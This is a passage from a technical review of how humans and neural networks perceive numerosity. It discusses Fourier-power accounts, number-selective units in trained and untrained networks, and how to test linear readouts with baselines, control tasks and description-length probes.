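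A test with unequal dots shows that the model does not simply compute the corrected perimeter. Park and colleagues compared 15 equal dots with an array of the same total area made up of 12 dots with a radius of 2.5 pixels and three with a radius of 10 pixels. The corrected perimeter of the mixed array is 9.6, but the model's response fell by only 5.9%, equivalent to a little over one dot, judging by how steeply the response rises with count in the main simulation. The researchers cite an experiment in which people also underestimated arrays of mixed sizes, by about 5.5%, although those displays were different.

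Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022), in *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, start from the Fourier transform instead. The transform describes an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own orientation, strength and spatial frequency (the fineness of the stripes). For white objects on black, adding up the squared strengths gives total area again. Paul and colleagues add up the strengths without squaring them, stopping at a frequency that depends on the size of the objects, and call the result aggregate Fourier power.

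This sum barely depends on object size, because halving an object's width spreads its waves over four times the area of the frequency plane but makes each wave a quarter as strong. The sum should grow roughly with the square root of the number of objects, because waves from randomly placed objects partly reinforce and partly cancel one another. Paul and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.47 for up to 175 dots, close to the 0.5 of a square root, so four times as many dots give about 1.9 times the sum. Spacing the dots farther apart raises the sum only slightly.

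Fourier power can also change when the number of objects stays the same. It rises in proportion to the contrast between objects and background, although contrast has little effect on the number people see. Compared with circles, triangles have more power and most stars have less. Tight crowding lowers both Fourier power and the number people see.

Park and colleagues object that the calculation requires a frequency cut-off that depends on the size of the dots, which a visual system has no obvious way to determine in advance. Paul and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that power in higher frequency bands is also proportional to count, so the exact cut-off should not matter. For disks, it does matter, because a fixed cut-off includes more bands from a large disk than from a small one. At high cut-offs, the sum grows roughly with the square root of total perimeter. Fourier power is therefore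 closer to a measure of perimeter than of count unless the cut-off adapts to the objects.

Paul and colleagues also compared Fourier power with 16 published response curves from artificial networks, half from Stoianov and Zorzi's deep belief network and half from an untrained convolutional network. The curves followed Fourier power more closely than log count. But a simple quadratic curve fitted them equally well, so the comparison is better evidence of how the responses level off at high counts than of what the networks compute. A much better test would be to show the networks images in which shape changes Fourier power but not count.

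### A sense of number or a sense of magnitude?

Psychologists have long argued over whether people perceive number directly, through a dedicated number sense, or infer it by combining several continuous magnitudes, such as area and density.

Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012), in *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, provide evidence for the second view. They designed dot arrays in which no single visual property gave information about number, yet people's estimates still changed with those properties. Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021), in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, describe bees that had learned to tell numbers apart under conventional controls. Further tests showed that the bees were using continuous cues, even though their behaviour had the usual signs of a number sense.

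People could have a number sense and still show these biases if other cues distort it. In DeWind's data, every person was biased, but number was still the main influence on most people's judgments. The magnitude view is correct only if the other cues account for the whole judgment.

*Number As a Primary Perceptual Attribute* (Anobile, Cicchini and Burr, 2015) argues that people perceive number directly rather than inferring it from simpler image measurements. Its clearest evidence is that people see fewer objects when thin lines join dots, even though the lines add material to the picture. Each connection lowers the perceived number about as much as removing a dot. Fourier power does not explain this effect. Paul and colleagues found that a connected pair has more power than the two dots alone. When they rotated the lines to break the connection, the power stayed the same, although people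 see more objects in the broken version.

Anobile and colleagues also cite an experiment by Arrighi, Togoli and Burr on adaptation, the change in perception that follows prolonged exposure to a stimulus. An array of dots seemed to contain fewer dots after people watched a rapid series of flashes in one place, and more after they watched a slow series. The shift was about 30%. Flashes in one place don't share density or total area with a cloud of dots, so a purely visual texture cue cannot produce this effect.

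The magnitude view fits crowded displays better than sparse ones. Dakin and colleagues proposed in 2011 that people judge both number and density from the ratio of fine to coarse filter responses. In their experiment, doubling the density of an array raised its perceived number by 9%. Anobile and colleagues repeated the test at three densities and found this bias only at the highest, about ten dots per square degree of visual angle (a degree is roughly the width of a finger at arm's length). They conclude that people estimate number when they can make out separate items and judge texture when they cannot.

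Brain imaging has not settled whether the visual system responds to count or to simpler image measurements. Paul and colleagues scanned 11 people and found that responses in early visual areas followed Fourier power slightly better than log count. Responses in higher areas, where groups of neurons prefer particular numbers, followed count slightly better than Fourier power. The median difference in variation explained was about half a percentage point in the early areas and one percentage point in the higher ones. Anobile and colleagues had seen no physiological evidence that adaptation to number works through texture mechanisms in the primary visual cortex. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* later reported that adaptation to higher numbers weakens responses there, and that the effect grows in later areas. The primary visual cortex may therefore contribute to the adaptation,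 but this result does not show that the adaptation begins there.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people judge a contrast measure instead of number or use it to work out number. Dakin and colleagues proposed that people judge the filter ratio instead of number. Paul and colleagues present Fourier power as a step toward number, and later processing would correct it for contrast and convert it to a proper scale. Park and colleagues likewise regard the normalised response as an input to number judgments.

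The second interpretation is reasonable because any system that gets a count from pixels has to compute something else first, so finding an intermediate measurement inside it is not evidence against a representation of count. But the same argument could also be made for a system whose final output follows the intermediate measurement even when it differs from the true count, and calling that output a count would be misleading. The two interpretations make different predictions only for images where the intermediate measurement and the true count differ.

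The connected dots are images of this kind for people, whose judgments follow the perceived objects. The evidence for deep belief networks is more limited. Testolin and colleagues argue that count emerges as a partly separate factor in the network's code, though other magnitudes still influence it. Their results rule out total area or total perimeter as the sole basis of the trained networks' choices. They can't rule out the corrected perimeter, because it always varies with the count when the dots are equal in size.

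## What does a successful linear readout prove?

When a readout estimates count accurately, some weighted sum of the activations rises and falls with the number of objects in the pictures tested. But the readout may have memorised its examples, the network may have done just as well before training, or the weighted sum may follow the length of the objects' outlines rather than their number. Researchers can rule out such explanations by comparing the readout's error with that of simpler baselines and by changing the pictures.

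### Fitting a readout

To fit a linear readout, researchers run labelled pictures through the frozen network and record the activations. They then find the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (Nᵢ − b − w·zᵢ)² + λ Σ wⱼ²,

where Nᵢ is the true count in picture i and zᵢ is that picture's list of activations. The first sum is ordinary least squares. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without a penalty, the fit may settle on huge positive and negative weights that cancel out in the fitting pictures but not in new ones.

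If there are more activations than pictures, a linear readout can usually fit any labels. For example, if one picture produces the activations (1, 0, 2) and another produces (0, 1, 1), the weights (40, 3, 0) give counts of 40 and 3, and the weights (3, 40, 0) give the reverse. Real experiments often have more activations than pictures. Cho and colleagues fitted readouts to 43,264 activations of AlexNet using 14,400 pictures. For comparisons between two pictures, they had 86,528 activations per pair and only 800 pairs. A readout of that size could probably fit all 800 pairs perfectly even if their labels were random.

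Overfitting is also a problem when pictures slightly outnumber activations. For example, a code of 256 random numbers carries no information about the picture. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 50, an unpenalised readout of that code fitted on 300 pictures has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 5.5 on those pictures and 38 on new ones. With 25,000 fitting pictures, the errors are 14.4 and 14.5, about the same as for a constant guess. D'Amato and colleagues used 25,000 fitting pictures for 256 activations, so overfitting can't explain much of their result.

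A readout must be judged only by its error on held-out pictures that were not used to choose λ or decide when to stop fitting. Cho and colleagues used a tenth of their pictures to decide when to stop and another tenth for the final score. They also drew the pictures for fitting pairs and test pairs from separate pools, because a readout that has memorised one picture has an advantage on every pair that includes it.

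### A ladder of baselines

The weakest baseline is a constant guess, which has a mean error of 12.5 when counts are spread evenly from 1 to 50. A readout with a lower error than this uses information related to count.

The constant guess also lets us compare errors across picture sets. D'Amato and colleagues report a mean error of 1.12 on a set of dot pictures with counts from 7 to 28, lower than the 1.71 on their original squares. But a constant guess would be off by only about 5.5 on average on the dots if the counts are spread evenly. The readout's error is therefore about 80% lower than the constant guess's on the dots and 86% lower on the squares.

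Even when a readout is less accurate than a constant guess, the activations may still encode the count. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, a readout of an untrained Swin-T, an image transformer, had a mean error of 8.18, compared with 7.48 for always giving the median answer. But another readout of the same network picked the picture with more dots 86.5% of the time. The first readout chose among 30 separate categories, and its fitting procedure treated near misses the same as large errors.

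A more demanding baseline fits the same kind of readout to image measurements alone. The inputs are each image's total area, total perimeter, average object size and convex hull, along with the squares and logarithms of these values. If the network's activations predict the number of objects no better than this baseline, there is no reason to think the network represents anything beyond those measurements.

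This baseline could be hard to beat on the squares that D'Amato and colleagues used. They held total area roughly constant and varied the sizes within each picture, which they argue isolates number from other visual features. When total area is constant, however, the square of total perimeter is proportional to count divided by 1 + v², where v is the relative spread of the side lengths. If v lay between 0.4 and 0.6 in every picture, a rescaled squared perimeter would always be within 8% of the true count. Its mean error would be at most about 2 and probably less, close to the network's 1.71.

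Language researchers have begun to require such baselines. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether test questions leaked into a language model's training data, calls for a baseline that is the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), one of the probes must beat a classifier based on weighted word frequencies by at least 10 percentage points.

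Researchers can also check whether a readout's mistakes vary with an image measurement when the count stays the same. Kondapaneni and Perona (2024) did this for brightness, total area and convex hull in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*. Their network was trained to recognise whether someone had put down, taken away or shaken objects, rather than to reconstruct images. They found no large systematic effect of any of the three measurements in close comparisons, such as 16 against 18 objects. They did not test total perimeter.

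Raw pixels are another baseline. If a linear readout works better on the encoder's features than on the pixels, the encoder has made the count easier to read than it was in the image. The pixel baseline is easy to beat when the objects' total area is constant.

Principal components are a fairer comparison for a compressed code. They are the directions in which the pictures vary most, and the first 256 give the lowest squared reconstruction error of any 256-number code that is encoded and decoded using only weighted sums. Each component is a weighted sum of pixels, so a linear readout of the components is still a linear readout of the pixels, but with far fewer weights to fit. Both codes are the same size, so if a trained encoder with 256 numbers does much better, its advantage must come from nonlinear processing.

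Random nonlinear processing may be enough for a linear readout to succeed, so the untrained encoder is the most important baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" with standard statistics. In the paper's equivalent, a simple probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights. The paper recommends treating the randomised network as the null hypothesis. For example, if a trained network is compared with 19 random ones and is no better than they are, it has only a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest.

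The paper also suggests other comparisons, including partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. A rotation is useless for testing a linear readout, because rotating the readout's weights to match gives the same score. But a rotation mixes the individual units together, so it could test whether number-selective units are special.

D'Amato and colleagues compared their network with one that also learned from count labels, but that comparison shows only how much room for improvement remained. The main text gives no results for any of these baselines, from a constant guess to an untrained encoder, so readers can't tell from the mean error of 1.71 how much training contributed.

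### Random labels and description length

Many of these precautions come from research on language models, where probes became common before researchers agreed on how to interpret them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe learning the task itself rather than from information in the representation. Their main example was predicting each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the one assigned to each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

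| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe can also learn almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

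Control tasks are harder to design for count, because random pictures don't recur the way words do. If researchers give each picture a random count, no readout can predict the labels of new pictures, so the held-out error matches that of the constant guess. They could instead rename the counts, so that every picture of 7 objects gets the label 31, say. But a readout with a separate category for each count, like the one Cho and colleagues used, would score the same as it did with the true counts.

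A closer equivalent to word identity is a feature that recurs across pictures and is unrelated to count. Researchers could divide the picture into a grid, give every cell a random number from 1 to 50, and label each picture with the number of the cell that contains its largest object. A readout that learns these labels well is flexible enough to compute arbitrary labels from position information.

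Results from a control task would still need careful interpretation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for Hewitt and Liang's control task only memorises, so the task looks little like real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity ranked a probe as the worst of those tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. It also questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, since the model's activations may contain the information needed for the control task. A model trained to reconstruct images, for example, certainly has to store where the largest object is.

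A different kind of shuffle suits count better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes internal states from different positions in a language model's written reasoning. Position alone helps to predict the labels, so one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. For count, researchers could group pictures with nearly equal total area and total perimeter, then shuffle the counts within each group. The shuffled counts would keep their relation to area and perimeter but lose any other relation to the pictures. If the readout does no better with the real counts than with the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that it uses anything more than area and perimeter. When all the objects are equal squares, every picture in a group has the same count, so shuffling changes nothing and the test can't show whether the readout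 uses anything more.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of learning. Imagine that two people have the same activations but only one has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the method, she proceeds as follows:

1. She sends a small first block of labels without any compression, at a cost of log₂K bits each for K possible labels.
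2. Both people fit the same readout to the labels sent so far.
3. She uses the readout's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the readout gives probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. They refit the readout on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels are left.

The total is the description length. It is short if the readout ends up accurate and becomes accurate after only a few examples.

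Voita and Titov found that a probe on one layer of ELMo was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. They also compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. Accuracy was similar, at 97.8% for the trained version and 95.7% for the random one, but the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

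The same calculation works for count. Without compression, a label between 1 and 50 takes log₂50, or about 5.6, bits, so the labels for 25,000 pictures take about 141,000 bits. If a trained readout has a mean error of 1.71 and its errors follow a bell curve of constant width, each label takes about 3.1 bits. If one encoder needs 500 labelled pictures to reach this accuracy and another needs 10,000, with no compression until then, the totals are about 80,000 and 104,000 bits, although both encoders reach the same mean error. Zorzi and Testolin found a related difference when they limited the number of labelled pairs, since the readout of their random network needed many examples to work well.

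Both methods remain in use. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends using control tasks, choosing the simplest adequate probe, and repeating the test with different random seeds and data splits. The survey treats a successful probe as a source of hypotheses for causal tests.

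### From new pictures to new counts

Researchers have to change the pictures to find out what the weighted sum measures, because they cannot learn this from baselines. Some changes are much more demanding tests than others.

The least demanding test applies the readout to new pictures of the same kind. Success rules out memorisation, but any cue that correlated with count in the pictures used to fit the readout still does in the test pictures. D'Amato and colleagues also had the network redraw the test pictures, encoded the redrawn versions, and applied the existing readouts without refitting. Accuracy was about the same, so the network's reconstructions preserve whatever the readouts rely on, which could be count or a related cue.

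A somewhat harder test changes the size or spacing of the objects and refits the readout. D'Amato and colleagues did this with two new sets of pictures of squares. In one, all the squares in a picture had the same side length, either 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 pixels. In the other, the squares lay inside a circle with one of five radii. Mean errors ranged from 1.76 to 2.65 across the sizes and from 1.78 to 2.30 across the radii. A readout can therefore still estimate number from the encoder's output for pictures unlike those the encoder was trained on.

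However, a readout that is refitted for each set can use a different shortcut each time. In the original pictures, total area was nearly constant, so it was useless as a cue to number, but perimeter was informative. In the set with different radii, all the squares apparently have the same size, which would make total area exactly proportional to count. A refitted readout could use area instead of perimeter. The low errors across radii are therefore weak evidence that the model encodes number.

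The set with different sizes is more informative, because D'Amato and colleagues appear to have fitted one readout to all five sizes together. Fifty squares with a side of 4 cover the same area as two squares with a side of 20, so total area alone could not give the count across the whole set. Total perimeter has the same problem. The area-corrected perimeter would still work, since it equals the count when all the squares in an image are the same size.

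Any probe's accuracy depends on the data used to fit it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which uses probes to look for signs that language models plan rhymes ahead, warns that a probe's accuracy may partly reflect peculiarities of that data.

Applying the same readout to the new pictures is a stricter test, because the readout can't be refitted to use a different shortcut. Stoianov and Zorzi apparently did this for their control sets in 2012. Cho and colleagues fitted comparison readouts on pictures in which most dots were black and tested them on pictures in which most were white, and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 95.8% in the ordinary test to 92.0% for the trained AlexNet, and from 93.2% to 85.8% for the untrained one. The advantage of training therefore grew from 2.6 to 6.2 percentage points, which means the ordinary test had understated it by more than half.

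If a fixed readout fails, that doesn't prove that the representation lacks information about the number of objects. The same directions may still vary with the number, but with a different offset or scale.

Unseen combinations are harder still. The readout has already encountered every count and every object size, but not together. Suppose researchers fit readouts on pictures of five large squares (with a side of 20 pixels) and twenty small ones (with a side of 10), then swap the sizes. The table gives the answers of readouts that secretly rely on other cues:

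| Picture | Total area | Total perimeter | Estimate from object size | Estimate from perimeter | Estimate from corrected perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting: 5 large | 2,000 | 400 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fitting: 20 small | 2,000 | 800 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Test: 5 small | 500 | 200 | 20 | −2.5 | 5 |
| Test: 20 large | 8,000 | 1,600 | 5 | 50 | 20 |

All three readouts are perfect on the fitting pictures, but the ones based on object size and perimeter fail after the swap. The readout based on corrected perimeter would fail only if the new combinations included elongated shapes or squares of unequal size.

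The hardest test uses counts outside the fitted range. For example, the readout is fitted on images of 1 to 25 objects and tested on images of 26 to 50. A readout with one category per count will fail because it has no categories above 25. A readout that produces a number can succeed if the activations keep changing at the same rate with each added object.

Kondapaneni and Perona's network shows that this kind of extrapolation is possible, at least for a network trained on actions. It had learned from scenes with at most three objects. For one set of pictures with 14, 16 and 18 objects, in which brightness fell as the count rose, it estimated 12.8, 14.0 and 16.6, which are too low but in the right order.

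A linear readout can fail to extrapolate even when the model's activations represent count perfectly. If one activation equaled the logarithm of count exactly, a linear readout fitted on counts from 1 to 25 would estimate 26 for a picture of 50 objects. A fairer test would also try a readout of log count.

### Nonlinear readouts and mixed codes

A linear readout can underestimate a network even when it is fitted and tested on the same range of counts. With the same imagined logarithmic code, a readout fitted and tested on all counts from 1 to 50 would have a mean error of about 5.0, even though the code contains the exact count, because no straight line fits a logarithmic curve well. That error is close to the 5.08 that D'Amato and colleagues report for their network with 50 nats of capacity. Their network's code has many activations, and its low capacity also affects it in other ways, so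 this is only one possible reason for its error. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case from language research in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than comparable linear probes did.

A nonlinear readout avoids this problem but does more of the computation itself. If a code held the total area and total perimeter of a set of equal squares in separate activations, a nonlinear readout could calculate the number of squares by squaring the perimeter and dividing by 16 times the area. If the code held a list of positions, a flexible enough readout could count the entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites an extreme case from Sutter and colleagues (2025), who showed that a flexible enough mapping can match even a random network to almost any chosen explanation.

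It is therefore best to report both linear and nonlinear readouts, each with all the baselines. If a nonlinear readout succeeds where a linear one fails, and does much better on the trained encoder than on pixels or an untrained encoder, training has probably made the count easier to extract, though not with a linear readout. If the nonlinear readout does equally well on all three, it probably computes the count itself.

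Even a perfect linear readout does not show that the network represents count separately from other quantities. Suppose one activation equals N + 10p and another equals p, where N is the number of dots and p is the proportion that are white. Subtracting ten times the second from the first gives N exactly, even though neither activation represents count alone. More generally, any reversible linear mixing of the activations leaves the best linear readout's accuracy unchanged, so we cannot tell from accuracy whether count is mixed with other quantities.

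Cho and colleagues measured this dependence by removing the main directions that carry the proportion of white dots while leaving the count readout unchanged. In two trained classifiers, DenseNet121 and Swin-T, the readouts initially had almost equal mean errors of 1.42 and 1.44. After the removal, the error rose by 2.04 in DenseNet121 but by only 0.21 in Swin-T. They tested only one copy of each network, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two architectures in general, but it shows that readouts with almost equal accuracy can differ greatly in how much they depend on another quantity.

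### What each test excludes

The table assumes that researchers measure every error on held-out pictures. None of these tests shows that the model itself uses the count. Showing that requires intervening on the model's activity.

| Successful test | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| The readout beats a constant guess on new pictures of the same kind | The readout has only memorised its examples or the typical count |
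| It beats a readout of area, perimeter and other image measurements | The activations add nothing to those measurements |
| It beats readouts of raw pixels and their principal components | Count was already as easy to read from the picture or from a linear compression of it |
| It beats readouts of several untrained encoders | The architecture alone makes count readable |
| It does much worse on random labels, or needs a much longer description for them | The readout is flexible enough to produce almost any answer |
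| It does worse after shuffling counts among pictures with equal area and perimeter | The readout uses only area and perimeter |
| A refitted readout works for new sizes or spacings | The code is usable only for pictures like those in training |
| A fixed readout works for new sizes or spacings | The readout needs a different shortcut for each set of pictures |
| A fixed readout works for unseen combinations of count and size | The readout follows a cue that happened to go with count in the fitting pictures |
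| A fixed readout works for counts outside the fitted range | The readout only recognises familiar counts |
| A fixed readout still works after removal of the directions for another quantity | The estimate of count depends on that quantity's directions |

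## Do untrained networks and object classifiers show the same number sensitivity?

The best-known studies of number-selective units used networks trained to name the objects in photographs, networks trained on unlabelled images by methods other than reconstruction, and untrained networks with random weights. These are the baseline that a network trained to reconstruct images must exceed before its number sensitivity can be credited to that training.

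### Number-selective units in an object classifier

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a convolutional network to sort about 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. This type of network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. After training, it correctly categorized 49.9% of new photographs. The researchers then removed the part that chooses the category, showed the rest of the network pictures of 1 to 30 dots, and recorded the activity of all 37,632 units in the last remaining layer.

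The pictures came in three sets. In the standard set, all dots were about the same size. In the first control set, the total area of the dots and the average distance between them were the same at every count. The second control set mixed circles, rectangles, ellipses and triangles, and kept the convex hull constant for counts above four. Each set had seven pictures for each of 16 counts, making 336 pictures across the three sets.

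The researchers tested each unit with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups of pictures with the variation inside each group. They called a unit number-selective if it met three conditions:

1. Its activity differed between counts, with p below 0.01.
2. Its activity did not differ significantly between the three sets.
3. The effect of count did not differ significantly from one set to another.

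The test picked out 3,601 units, or 9.6%. Each responded most to one count, its preferred number, and less and less to counts further away. The response curves were roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, like those of neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex. Of these units, 78% preferred 1, 2, 4 or 6, and only 19 preferred 22.

Nasr and colleagues also trained a small network with 16 hidden units to judge whether two pictures contained the same number of dots, using only the number-selective units as input. It was right for 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so the selected units carry usable information about count. The researchers did not train a second network on the other 34,031 units, so the result doesn't show whether the selected units carry more of this information than the rest.

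The paper concludes that number selectivity can arise "simply as a by-product of exposure to natural visual stimuli". A month earlier, DeWind's *The number sense is an emergent property* (2019) had also reported units in an object classifier whose responses varied with the number of dots but not with their size or spacing. DeWind more cautiously attributed this to some combination of the network's architecture and the demands of recognising objects. Testing an untrained copy of the network can separate these two causes.

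### Why more pictures left fewer units

Zhang and Wu, in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), applied the same test to an untrained network and found that 12.8% of its units were number-selective, a higher share than in the trained one. They also repeated the test with more pictures on an object classifier. The table includes a network with the same architecture that they trained to count.

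| Network | Pictures per combination of count and set | Units that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Object classifier (Nasr and colleagues) | 7 | 9.6% |
| Object classifier | 20 | about 2% |
| Object classifier | 80 | none |
| Untrained network | 7 | 12.8% |
| Network trained to count | 100 | about 60% |
| Network trained to count, shown more varied object sizes | 100 | none |

Chance explains only a small part of the result, although Zhang and Wu argue that 336 pictures are far too few for a layer of 37,632 units and that many units therefore passed by chance. If every unit's activity were random, about 376 units (1%) would still meet the first condition, but almost ten times as many did. Adding pictures wouldn't remove the false positives either, because their rate stays at 1% however many pictures are used. With 80 pictures per combination, fewer units passed than would have passed in a layer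 with purely random activity.

The second and third conditions explain the decline. A unit meets them when the test detects no effect of image type, and a small test misses most small effects. Suppose a unit's average activity differs slightly between the three sets, with a standard deviation one tenth as large as the unit's variation between pictures of the same kind. The test detects this difference about 16% of the time with seven pictures per combination, about 59% of the time with 20, and almost always with 80. The same unit therefore usually qualifies as number-selective with seven pictures per combination, but almost never with 80.

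Zhang and Wu are right that the original test did not show that single units encode number abstractly, because with enough pictures, every unit in the classifier responded to image type in some way. Their stronger conclusion, that the object classifier has no number sense, doesn't follow. A unit whose activity doubles between 5 and 10 dots and changes by 1% between image types would detect count very well, yet it would fail the test once there were enough pictures to reveal the 1%. A better criterion would limit the size of the image-type effect relative to the count effect, instead of requiring that the image-type effect be statistically undetectable.

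Most units in the network trained to count passed even with 100 pictures per combination, but this network had learned from 9,600 labelled pictures from the three sets, and its training had rewarded giving the same answer whichever set a picture came from. It chose the right one of 16 counts for 95.6% of new pictures of the same kinds. When Zhang and Wu increased the variation in object size by half, overall accuracy fell to 64.2%, with 95.3% for a single object and 36.3% for 30.

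When there were 100 of these more varied pictures per combination, no unit passed the test for number selectivity. The network was still right almost two thirds of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing among 16 answers. A layer can evidently carry a good deal of information about count without any number-selective units.

Brandes, Groot and Alhama suspected that earlier object classifiers had done badly because dot pictures look nothing like photographs. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (2025), they therefore trained and tested networks with the same architecture on computer-rendered pictures of everyday objects such as bottles and doughnuts. With 16,000 test pictures, only 147 units (0.39%) in the object classifier and 19 units (0.05%) in a network trained to count passed the test for number sensitivity. The counting network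 still had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of about 0.64 on familiar objects, compared with about 0.06 for guessing.

Brandes and colleagues conclude that the count is spread over the activity of many units. They cite an experiment by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger in which leaving out the number-selective units made count easier to decode from an object classifier. Their own object classifier did poorly even when they fitted a decoder to whole layers. But they note that their test used 16 closely spaced counts, whereas Chapalain's team used six widely spaced ones.

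Units that are number-selective before training also seem to matter little once a network learns to count. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (2023) identified units that had a preferred number before number training and kept it afterwards. Disconnecting these units from the output left accuracy at 99.7%, while disconnecting all the others reduced it to 25%.

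The reported totals are also higher than the number of different detectors. The last layer of Nasr's network has 768 filters, each applied at 49 positions. Units that share a filter compute the same function on different parts of the picture, so one filter that happens to respond well to dots could contribute dozens of number-selective units.

### Can random weights produce a number sense?

Zhang and Wu thought that finding number-selective units in an untrained network was absurd enough to discredit the test. In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (January 2021), Gwangsu Kim, Jaeson Jang and colleagues instead proposed that random connections are enough to produce a basic number sense, which could explain why newborn animals have one.

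In an earlier conference abstract, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an untrained network by taking an AlexNet trained to classify photographs and shuffling the weights within each convolutional layer. Shuffling destroys the learned patterns but keeps the learned weight values, including how large they are and how many are negative. This baseline therefore differs slightly from the one in the published study, where the weights were drawn at random from the start.

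*Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2021), a summary from the team's university, gives three reasons to think the selectivity is real.

One is that the tuned units follow the Weber–Fechner law, as neurons do. Zhang and Wu saw similar curves in their untrained networks and dismissed them as a product of the small sample. Selection can create a peak, because if researchers group units with random activity by the count at which each happened to respond most, each group's average will peak at that count. But the average should then be flat at all other counts. The actual curves slope down gradually on both sides, so the units must respond to count or to something that changes with it.

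The team's second reason is that the untrained units support a comparison task even when total area or dot size favours the wrong picture. This is better evidence than the curves, because a readout can't do well on new pictures by exploiting accidents in the pictures used to select the units. It also rules out total area and dot size as the only cues. Total perimeter is harder to exclude because it follows count more closely. Units that fail the selectivity test may carry the same information, so success on the task is better evidence about the layer than about number-selective units in particular.

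The third reason is a proposed mechanism. As dots are added, some units in earlier layers become steadily more active and others less active. A later unit that combines the two kinds can respond most to a number in between. For example, one unit's activity might rise until there are 8 dots and then level off, while another's stays level until 8 and then falls. A unit that adds the two responds most to 8 dots. Random weights produce many such combinations, with peaks at different numbers.

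This explanation is compatible with a result from Nasr and colleagues that had seemed to rule it out. They silenced all the "summation units" they had identified in their classifier, whose activity steadily rises or falls with the number of objects, and the tuned units remained. But they looked for summation units only among those that had already passed the test for number selectivity. A unit whose activity rises with number but also depends somewhat on image type would have failed that test, so they would not have silenced it.

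The mechanism makes number tuning in random networks much easier to explain, but it also makes the tuning weaker evidence that they represent number. The rising units only need to track something that increases with the number of dots, such as total area or the amount of edge, for their combination to produce peaks. A peak alone therefore doesn't show whether a unit is tuned to number or to an amount of contrast, which depends on how well the earlier units ignore dot size.

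By 2021, Nasr and Nieder were citing untrained networks in support of their own view. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, they write that number-tuned units emerge with or without training on object recognition, which suggests that the number sense relies on mechanisms inherent in the visual system. That position is reasonable, but it abandons the original idea that exposure to natural images produces the selectivity. It also means that finding such units in a model trained on reconstruction doesn't show what the model learned from that training.

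### What training on photographs adds

Cho and colleagues, whose group includes Jang, later tested this question with 20 pairs of AlexNets. Both networks in a pair started from the same random weights, but only one learned to classify photographs. On the usual tests, training made little difference. Number-selective units made up 7.7% of units in the untrained networks and 5.7% in the trained ones, although the trained units were more sharply tuned. A linear readout of 256 selected units scored 85.4% on the comparison task with training and 84.5% without. Across eight combinations of dot and background colours, the advantage of training ranged from 0.9 to 6.4 percentage points.

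A readout of all 43,264 activations in the layer shows a somewhat larger benefit from training. For counts from 1 to 30, its mean error was 1.85 in the untrained networks and 1.27 in the trained ones, compared with 7.48 for always giving the median answer. Relative to that constant guess, the error was 75% lower with the untrained networks and 83% lower with the trained ones. The reduction was 86% for the autoencoder that D'Amato and colleagues trained on squares. That autoencoder used different pictures and a far smaller code, so the figures can't be used to rank the networks, but they show that a random network can produce most of an error reduction that looks excellent.

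The baseline also varies greatly between architectures. An untrained DenseNet121 picked the picture with more dots 97.4% of the time, slightly more often than the trained version (96.8%). An untrained EfficientNet-B0 did so 58.9% of the time, and training raised this to 96.0%. An untrained network is therefore a fair baseline only for a trained network of the same architecture.

### When count and proportion disagree

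The effect of training was easier to see in a harder task, which Cho and colleagues adapted from a study of children by Hamamouche and Cordes. Each picture contained black and white dots, and a linear readout had to pick the picture with the higher proportion of white ones. Sometimes that picture contained fewer white dots, as when 4 of 6 dots were white in one picture and 5 of 10 in the other. In the original study, younger children did no better than chance on these pairs, and older children did better.

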